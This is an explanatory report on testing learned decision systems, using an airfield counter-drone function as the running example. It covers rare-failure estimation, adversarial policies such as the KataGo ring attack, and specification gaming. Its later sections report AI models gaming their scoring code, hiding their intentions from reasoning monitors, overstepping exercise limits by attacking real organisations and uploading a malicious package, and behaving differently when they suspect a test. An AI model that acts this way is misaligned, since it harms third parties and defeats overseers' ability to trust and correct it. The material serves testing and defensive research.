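Suppose the function fails only in engagements with a slow drone among 200 birds in heavy rain. It fails in one of every ten of these, and they make up 1 in 10,000 engagements in the natural mix, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the testers simulate only these engagements, they occur 10,000 times as often as in the natural mix, so the testers weight each failure by 1/10,000. In 900 runs about 90 fail, and the estimate is 90/900 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100,000. The relative error is again 10%, but after 900 runs instead of 10 million.

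Real gains are smaller because nobody knows q in advance. Uesato and colleagues built it from their failure predictor. To get an estimate within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time, they needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the racing car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), from NASA, builds q from failures that a reinforcement learning adversary has found. For long runs, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) lets q change with the situation at each step, and reports more accurate estimates than earlier methods on four systems.

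Another approach, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, as *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains. The testers find the score that the worst 10% of runs fall below, then sample only scenarios that score below it, find the worst 10% of those, and so on. Five steps reach events with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The method needs a graded score, so it would not have suited Uesato's agents, whose runs were scored only as pass or fail.

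Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the search has missed a way to fail. Suppose the airfield's function also fails on some objects with garbled replies in snow, which adds 5 failures in 100,000 and raises the true rate to 6 in 100,000. Testers who simulate only slow drones in the rain will still report a rate of 1 in 100,000, with an error of 10%.

The formula is correct on average only if q gives some chance to every scenario that can fail. The testers could meet that condition by running 1,800 engagements and drawing half from the natural mix. The estimate would then be right on average over many campaigns, but the testers run only one, and its 900 natural runs have only about a 4% chance of including the failure in snow. If they don't include it, the testers would again report about 1 in 100,000. If they do, that one failure would have a weight of 2 and push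 the estimate to about 1 in 900, which is 19 times too high.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Very large weights are a warning sign, but they appear only after a run has hit the missed region. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running plain random simulation and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the computation and catches missed failures that are fairly common, but not one as rare as the failure in snow.

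### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues found no near collision in 82 of their 100 two-aircraft encounters. They point out that in each of these, either no near collision was reachable from the starting point or the search failed to find one. The search found more near collisions when given more computing time, so it had probably missed some in the 82.

A search that follows falling scores can miss a fault when the scores don't fall near it. If the counter-drone function fails only at speeds between 40.9 and 41.1 metres per second and altitudes between 99 and 101 metres, its score may stay high until just outside that range, leaving the search with nothing to follow. Evenly spread random runs would hit the range about once in 180,000 tries. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that common falsification methods usually cover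 only a limited part of the existing failures.

Testing harder scenarios is not enough, because a learned system that passes them may still fail easier ones. It may handle thirty drones in a snowstorm, for example, but mishandle a single drone on a clear day. For many older systems, engineers can test the worst case and assume that easier cases will pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that this assumption generally fails for self-driving software, which may pass a critical test and then fail a less critical one.

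Testers can check how well a search finds faults by planting some. They could make 20 copies of the function, each with a different known fault, and run the same search on all of them. If the search finds only 12 of the planted faults, then finding no faults in the real function is weak evidence that it has none. Finding all 20 would make that evidence stronger, but only for faults that resemble the planted ones.

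Testers should report which disturbances the search controlled. The ACAS X experiments, for example, simulated perfect sensors, so no amount of computing time would have revealed a failure caused by sensor noise.

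## Training an adversary to find exploits

Testers can train an opponent to find strategies that react to the defence, and not only single bad runs. Researchers call this opponent an adversarial policy, meaning an agent trained to make one particular fixed system fail.

### How the training works

Testers freeze the system under test, which researchers call the victim, and put it in a simulator with a second agent, the adversary. They reward the adversary only when the victim fails, not for flying well or resembling past opponents.

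Freezing the victim turns this into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the victim takes action b in situation s with probability π(b | s), and T(s′ | s, a, b) is the probability that the situation becomes s′ if the adversary takes action a at the same time. From the adversary's side, the situation then changes with probability

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the victim's actions b

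This depends only on s and a. The victim is in effect part of the environment, so any standard training program can search for a policy that does well in it.

At the airfield, the adversary could fly a hostile drone and earn a reward of 1 if the drone comes within 500 metres of the runway before the defence engages it. The testers would need a second adversary, rewarded whenever its drones' movements lead the function to recommend firing on a friendly aircraft. They would also have to keep both adversaries within the operating envelope, or the first might learn to fly at 120 metres per second.

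After training, testers watch the runs and work out what the adversary is doing. A high win rate for the adversary shows that the system has a fault, but engineers can't repair it until they know what it is.

Training an adversary requires some access to the victim. With black-box access, the adversary's trainers see only the actions the victim takes. Grey-box access also lets them run the victim's network on any input, and white-box access lets them read its weights as well. The airfield's testers have white-box access, while an enemy would normally have much less.

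### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, tried the method on contests between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the victims for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps by self-play, in which agents practise against older copies of their opponents. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, with only black-box access to its victim. This took about eight hours on four processor cores.

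In one contest, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a blocker has to stop it. The blocker that had trained alongside the runner won 47% of games. The adversary, playing as the blocker, won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues repeated the games with a runner that could not see its opponent. They replaced its readings of the blocker's position with a fixed, typical value.

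| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | about 1% |

When the runner couldn't see its opponent, it did worse against a normal blocker, but against the adversary it went from losing most games to winning 99% of them. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way.

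The airfield's testers could use the same method to diagnose an exploit. An enemy partly controls several of the function's 12 inputs, including speed, altitude and the number of objects approaching. If an adversary succeeds far less often when the testers fix one input at a typical value, the exploit probably depends on that input. Leaving it out of the fielded system may be a bad idea, though, since it presumably helps against ordinary attacks.

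Strange behaviour alone did not beat the runner. A blocker that flailed at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of games. A tester who tried a few odd opponents by hand would therefore have thought the runner was robust.

Gleave and colleagues also found that the attack worked much less well in sumo matches between four-legged robots than between humanoids. They put this down to the adversary being able to influence fewer position readings, 15 for the four-legged robots compared with 24 for the humanoids. A function with 12 inputs could still be vulnerable, because *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim and Soh, 2022) found that policies fail against an adversary even when they have few inputs and can observe the whole situation.

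Gleave and colleagues tried to repair the runner by retraining it against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had. The new adversary won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least made physical contact necessary.

### The attack on KataGo

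The robots in these contests were not especially good at their tasks, and a much stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested that idea in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learned from about 57 million games of self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures the amount of search.

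A new adversary loses every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started it against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. They then gradually increased KataGo's look-ahead. The adversary also looked ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict its replies, which required grey-box access.

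The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The adversary created positions where KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% and passed, although it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues added a hand-written rule against passing early, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The rule also created a new weakness, because it forced the patched program to play a losing move in some deadlocked positions where it should have passed.

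They then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no look-ahead | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million, it takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Extra look-ahead made KataGo harder to exploit, but not nearly enough to be a practical defence.

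Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on one graphics processor of the type used. That is about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, which took at least 15,881 GPU-days. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary first lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones. KataGo's surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary then surrounds, filling the empty points next to the ring until it can capture all of the ring's stones. KataGo could usually escape by capturing one of the adversary's groups in time, but its network evaluates rings poorly. For most of the game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Rings like this are rare in self-play,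 so the network probably had too few examples to learn from.

The adversary beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals, but loses to amateurs. Testing KataGo against increasingly strong opponents would not have exposed the flaw, because the adversary that exposed it would rank near the bottom in playing strength.

The attack also worked on programs the adversary had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both stronger than any human. Those rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies.

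Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, did far better after studying the adversary's games and learning the trick. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023) describes Pelrine as an amateur player. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

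### Three defences and their new adversaries

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, that started from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of games against the retrained program at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions of the hardened program and tried two more defences. In one, they retrained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of its input directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the program's vulnerability might come from its original design,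 which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods.

| Defence | New adversary | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
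| Nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last figure looks high because the transformer program had relatively little training. In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The network even has an input that marks such forbidden moves.

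None of the defences held, but they made the attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes Pelrine's attempts to copy the attacks against the December 2023 version of KataGo. Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the retrained ring attack before succeeding, but only twice with the larger ring before winning at 4,096 visits. Pelrine managed the gift attack only when KataGo had almost no look-ahead.

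In the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. After those rounds, KataGo beat every earlier adversary, so a tester who checked it only against those would have approved it. All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, and a human defender would barely notice the differences in the rings' size and shape. KataGo learned to handle the particular rings in its training but not rings in general.

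Adversaries can also fail for reasons unrelated to the victim. Three of the nine rounds ended with an adversary that did poorly, which made the KataGo versions from those rounds look robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence, and testers should train several adversaries from different starting points before concluding that a system is robust.

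### Attempts to close the gap

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) attributes the flaw to the difficulty of taking in a shape that covers much of the board, and adds transformer parts to a Go network to address it. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid network of this kind was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. KataGo's training run switched to transformers in August 2026. The new networks play better than the older ones, but the earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the flaw is gone.

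People still seem able to exploit Go programs, though the evidence here is a player's remark rather than a measurement. Ke Jie, a multiple-time champion who lost to AlphaGo, said on a livestream in August 2026 that humans can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing foolish-looking moves, even after giving the programs nine handicap stones (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026).

Retraining has had the same problem outside Go. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained an attacker against a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut the attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%, and successes at the original weak point fell by 96%. A new attacker then found a different weak point, which accounted for most of its successes. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic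 Security* (2026), opposing programs for robots adapted to each other for eight generations in each of two studies, and failures kept recurring. The paper suggests also checking new versions against old opponents, since a repair can bring back an earlier fault.

The most encouraging result comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacker to write prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, while several defending models train against it. The defenders' resistance to attacks kept out of training rose almost steadily. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender. Training against many varied opponents therefore looks more promising than patching one exploit at a time. However, attacks kept out of training are an easier test than a new adversary trained against the finished system, and Tseng and colleagues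 used such an adversary to break the nine-round defence.

Other work develops attacks that take fewer resources or are more realistic. The MADRID method, in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for situations in which a policy plays badly, with no need to train an attacker. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses the adversary's attacks on moments when one bad action by the victim does the most damage. *Keep on Going* (2025) takes a similar approach to disturbing a walking robot's sensors and motors, and uses the results to make the robot more robust.

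*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack through a third party that is on neither side. At the airfield, this would mean that a bystander's aircraft could set off the failure. According to the same paper, when an attacker takes over one member of a team, the team may fail just because it has lost a member. Making one member act at random was enough to raise the failure rate sharply. Testers should therefore also try a random opponent, as Gleave's team did, before crediting the trained adversary with finding an exploit.

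### Why average performance hid the flaw

A test on random cases estimates an average. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x in the testers' mix, and f(x) is 1 when the system fails in x and 0 otherwise, then

average failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x)

An opponent who can choose the scenario wants the largest f(x) among the scenarios he can bring about. If the system fails in any one of them, that maximum is 1, however small p(x) is for that scenario.

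Suppose the failing scenarios make up one millionth of the testers' mix. The probability that 100,000 random tests miss all of them is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

So nine times out of ten, the testers see no failure. They would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. An enemy who knows how to reach a failing scenario can do so on every attack. Even if such an enemy makes only 1% of the attacks, the overall failure rate is about 1%, or 10,000 times the average in the testers' mix.

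Exploits that require several moves are even harder to find by chance. If the counter-drone function fails against only one of the 9,765,625 sequences of ten manoeuvres, a test of 100,000 random flights has about a 99% chance of missing it.

KataGo, for example, still had its flaw after millions of games of self-play and several years of use by enthusiasts and professionals. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited it before they did. The opponents in all those games were trying to play well, so they had little reason to build the positions in which KataGo fails.

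Training an adversary helps because the adversary learns from partial success. It might still miss the ten-manoeuvre exploit if the first nine manoeuvres bring the drone no closer to success and so earn no reward. A search guided by scores fails for the same reason, and training first against weaker versions of the victim only sometimes solves the problem. Only a proof could show that a bounded region contains no exploit.

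### From the game board to the battlefield

Much of what made the KataGo attack possible would be missing in a war. The rules of Go are exact, so the simulator was perfect. The adversary had access to the whole board and could query the victim's network as often as its trainers liked. An enemy outside the airfield sees at most whether an interceptor launches. If an operator makes that decision, the enemy can infer only indirectly what the function recommended. The enemy also can't practise on the real defence for long. Gleave's adversaries needed 20 million steps, which would take two million drones at ten steps per attack.

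Capturing a copy of the system would remove most of these obstacles. An enemy who can run the captured software has at least grey-box access and can train an adversary in their own simulator. The same exploit would then work at every airfield that uses the same weights. Frozen weights keep the test results valid, but they also let the enemy train against a system that doesn't change. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack. In a weapon, such updates would put an untested function into combat.

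An enemy who hasn't captured a copy of the system can train his own for the same task and attack that surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that images altered to disrupt one game-playing policy also disrupt others trained on the same game. But the ring attack won only 3.5% to 6.1% of games when used unchanged against other Go programs, so an enemy should expect most attacks he develops on a surrogate to fail against the real system.

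An attacker may need only a few of his prepared tricks to work. If he has 20, each with an independent 5% chance of working on the real defence, trying each once gives him a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one that works. If all 20 depend on the same weakness, his chance is closer to 5%. Each attempt may use up only a cheap drone, and he can repeat a success until the defenders notice and repair the fault. Repeated encounters can therefore be enough for a modest search among prepared tricks, but not for training from scratch.

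People can also find exploits without any computing. *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (Hauptman, 2023) retells an episode from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA had built a system to detect people, and a squad of Marines got past it within a day by using simple disguises and moving in odd ways. According to Business Insider, the Marines had just spent six days helping to train the system, so they knew it better than an enemy would. This was also one experiment with a prototype, and detectors have improved a great deal since. Still, it shows that people who can guess what a detector has learned to look for can find such a weakness without millions of trials.

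An adversary trained in simulation would probably have missed the Marines' disguises. It can choose only actions that the simulator offers. A simulator built to test a person detector might let a soldier walk, run or crawl, but not hide inside something. Similarly, at the airfield, the adversary can vary a drone's path but can't invent a decoy. It may also win through a flaw in the simulator that no real drone could use, so testers have to confirm its exploits in flight.

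Testers can give their adversary advantages that an enemy may lack, including the learned function's weights, unlimited trials and a perfect view of its outputs. If several well-trained adversaries fail with these advantages, an enemy with fewer is less likely to succeed using the same kinds of moves. The test report should state how much computing the adversaries used and which actions they could take, since the failure of an adversary trained for one afternoon is very weak evidence that an enemy would also fail.

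When an adversary succeeds, testers need a way to judge how serious the exploit is. Tseng and colleagues propose comparing the system with a person of ordinary skill. The system fails this test if that person, taking over at the right moment and without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately have done much better. All their defended Go programs fail, because an amateur can stop the attacks almost every time. The airfield's testers could replay each exploit for experienced gunners. If the gunners reliably stop a drone that the function lets through, the function has added a weakness to the airfield's defences.

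Some of the adversaries should be people. The airfield could give a few soldiers a day to try to beat the defence with cheap drones and whatever materials they ask for. It could then add the tricks that worked to the simulator, so that later adversaries can build on them.

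## Checking whether the system has exploited its own tests

A learned decision system can itself exploit flaws in the training and tests its developers set up. This is called specification gaming, and it requires no plan or motive, because training keeps whatever behavior raises the score. Lost games eventually revealed KataGo's flaw, but a system that games its tests scores well on them, so testers have to be suspicious of very good results too.

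### The reward, the simulator and the evaluation

A good score can be misleading if the system has exploited flaws in the training reward, the simulator, or the evaluation, meaning the test cases and the code that scores the system on them. The airfield's counter-drone function could exploit any of these.

| Target | What the function does | Result in testing | Result in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Holds fire on doubtful objects, because a missed drone costs nothing | High reward, no unintended engagements | Hostile drones get through |
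| Simulator | Engages objects with a radar size of exactly 0.01 m², which the simulator gives to every hostile drone and nothing else | Nearly every recommendation is right | It ignores a real drone that measures 0.012 m² |
| Evaluation | Refers every hard case, and the scoring code leaves referrals out of the accuracy figure | 99% accuracy | The operator can't keep up |

A function can exploit its reward by holding fire on objects that are probably hostile. Suppose it earns 1 for each hostile drone stopped, −100 for force against anything else, −0.1 for a referral to the operator and 0 for a drone that gets through. If an object is hostile with probability p, recommending engagement earns an average of p − 100(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is more than about 99%. For an object that is 95% likely to be hostile, engaging earns −4.05 on average, referring earns −0.1 (if drones that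 the operator then stops don't count) and holding fire earns 0. Training therefore pushes the function to hold fire, although 19 out of 20 such objects are hostile. The developers have to change the reward, for example by adding a penalty for each drone that gets through, because a better simulator would not fix the problem.

### A perfect landing

In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design software for the gear that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 such episodes, reports that Feldt expected the search to take many generations. Almost immediately, the search produced nearly perfect controllers that could gently stop even heavy bombers.

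Feldt found no bug in the search program, so he suspected the simulated physics. Some controllers braked so hard that the force became too large a number for the simulator to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, as a five-digit odometer goes from 99999 to 00000. The scoring code treated zero force as no stress on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave full marks to controllers that would have applied an enormous force to a real aircraft.

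Other searches have exploited the way simulators save computing time. One simulator of soft robots took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's correction then pushed them along. The programmers fixed this by changing several settings.

Fixing one fault may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this. The next search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

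Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, partly for their entertainment value. The collection shows that such exploits occur in many kinds of simulator, but it can't show how often they occur.

### Wargames and hide-and-seek

In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a space wargame in which players spent a fixed budget on warships. His program EURISKO had tested designs in simulated battles and settled on a large number of slow, heavily armed ships, which won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again. Under the rules, damaged ships made a fleet less agile, so EURISKO's fleet destroyed its own.

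A real navy would care about its crews and about having ships left for the next battle, but the wargame's rules gave no points for either. The main source is Lenat's own account in *EURISKO* (1983). He sorted through the program's ideas between runs and gave himself about 60% of the credit, so the story is weaker evidence of what a program can find unaided than many retellings suggest. It is better evidence that a fleet can win a wargame by exploiting the rules, which matters if an armed force uses wargames to test a system that recommends tactics.

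*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes an exploit that appeared only late in training. At OpenAI, the researchers trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when no seeker could see them, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

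The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. The simulator let an agent push itself along wherever it stood, even on top of a box it was holding, so the box moved with it. The seekers began doing this only after hundreds of millions of games. A tester who had inspected the agents much earlier would have seen only sensible play and might have concluded that the simulator was sound. The airfield's testers should repeat their checks whenever the developers train the function for longer, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

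### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The 2020 contest mentioned in the first section, in which a learned agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0, is an example closer to weapons. DARPA paid the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to build the simulator and run the event. Heron Systems, a small company, built the winning agent. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) attributes the agent's success mainly to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. A US Navy squadron commander, writing for The War Zone, also listed these attacks first among the three things that stood out.

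The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not come within 500 feet of each other or face off directly. The limit prevents accidents, and it also makes sense in combat, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the debris.

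The contest's scoring helps to explain the tactic. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the rules and the Lockheed Martin agent that came second. The agents did not really fire. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2 degrees wide in front of its nose. The damage per second at a distance of d feet was

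(3000 − d) / 2500

Two aircraft closing at 1,250 feet per second cross that zone in two seconds. If one keeps the other in its cone throughout, it does 1 point of damage, as much as it would in one second at 500 feet. The rule deducted nothing for a near miss or for debris. Two of the three policies inside Lockheed's agent received rewards that did not depend on which side of the opponent they attacked from, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

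The simulator also gave the agents the opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise, and let them act 50 times a second. DeMay and colleagues call the perfect information unrealistic. At 1,000 feet the cone is only 35 feet across, so a sideways error of 20 feet in the opponent's estimated position could make an agent miss.

Dismissing the result as an exploit would be unfair, because the head-on attack was legal in the contest, a pilot at war might take the same shot, and Heron's agent also beat seven rival agents under the same rules. In *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), DARPA's program manager said only that the AI consistently beat a human pilot "in this limited environment". The contest did not show how much of Heron's advantage would remain with noisy sensors and a penalty for flying into debris. Later flights of the X-62A,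 a modified F-16, tested learned agents in the air.

DeMay and colleagues also warn that reward shaping, a common training aid, can encourage behaviour nobody intended. Agents rarely get a hit early in training, so developers often add smaller rewards for steps that experts consider useful, such as getting behind the opponent. DeMay and colleagues instead trained their own agents with a curriculum, a series of tasks that gradually become as hard as the real one. This can remove the need for the extra rewards, but it does not fix flaws in the final scoring.

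### The "rogue drone" of 2023

One of the best-known examples of specification gaming in a weapon is hypothetical. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In the story, the drone killed its operator, who kept refusing permission to fire. When its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower instead. Newspapers reported this as a real test, but the Air Force denied running any such simulation, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment.

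The story is therefore not evidence of how often trained systems behave this way. An agent rewarded only for destroyed sites would indeed lose points by obeying an operator's refusal. But the drone could have attacked its operator only if someone had built a simulator that allowed it and that kept awarding points after the operator's death. The airfield's function couldn't do anything similar, because it can only return "engage", "hold fire" or "refer" for an object on the radar.

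### Reward exploitation by language models

Language-model agents can write and run programs, which gives them many more ways to exploit a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported an example in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When asked to make a program faster, OpenAI's model o3 wrote code that found the correct answer in the scoring program's memory and returned it. o3 also interfered with the timing. METR found exploits in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of research tasks but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. It suggested that the difference was partly because o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

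Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers can check it for signs that the model is exploiting its tests. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), from OpenAI, found that this worked well until developers penalised suspicious reasoning during training. The model then kept exploiting the tests but learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

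In 2026, the exploits reached real systems. Anthropic and other testers run security exercises in which a model has to break into a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In one case, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

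Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although it had deliberately turned on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

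A mistaken belief about the simulation is therefore at best a partial explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to the situation as a simulation. The incidents are also a reason to physically disconnect the interceptors during an exercise, because a "simulation" setting may be wrong.

### Models that recognise a test

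The opposite problem is a system that behaves well because it has recognised a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often suspect they are being tested. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

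It is harder to say how much a model's behavior changes when it suspects it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal states during audits and judged that awareness of being in a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. The 43% figure is therefore a reason to distrust a good audit result, but evaluators can't use it to work out how much to adjust that result.

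These findings concern language-model agents. A network with 12 inputs and three outputs cannot reason about whether it is being tested, but training can still produce a response to test conditions. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria with small self-copying programs. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs evolved to stop copying themselves whenever they received those inputs.

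Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random mix that the programs met in normal running. Copying rates still rose, because programs had evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates during normal running.

### A second simulator

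Testers can check for exploits of the simulator by running the same function in a second simulator written by a different team. If the airfield's function stops 97% of hostile drones in the first simulator and 78% in the second, the testers should replay the runs where the results differ most. The comparison doesn't show which simulator is wrong, but it shows which flights might help them find out. It takes less work to rerun the original simulator with its time step cut in half, which would probably have exposed the soft robots' exploit.

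Some disagreement between test results means little. Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. Over a dogfight with 50 decisions a second, these differences sometimes changed who won. The researchers reduced the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two during training. The airfield's testers should therefore compare results over many runs and run the function on the hardware they will field.

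Testing the system in a second simulator does not reveal errors that both simulators share. If the teams that built them both assumed perfect sensors, or took their drone data from the same supplier, the two scores may agree and both be too high.

### Withheld scenarios

Testers can also withhold some scenarios from the developers. A function that has memorised the development cases will do worse on the withheld ones. But if the same program generates both sets, they will share any unintended patterns it produces. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated agents that were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the best agents just switched between eating and not eating. New scenarios with the same alternation would not have exposed this. The withheld scenarios should be written by someone who did not write the training scenarios,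 ideally from records of real flights.

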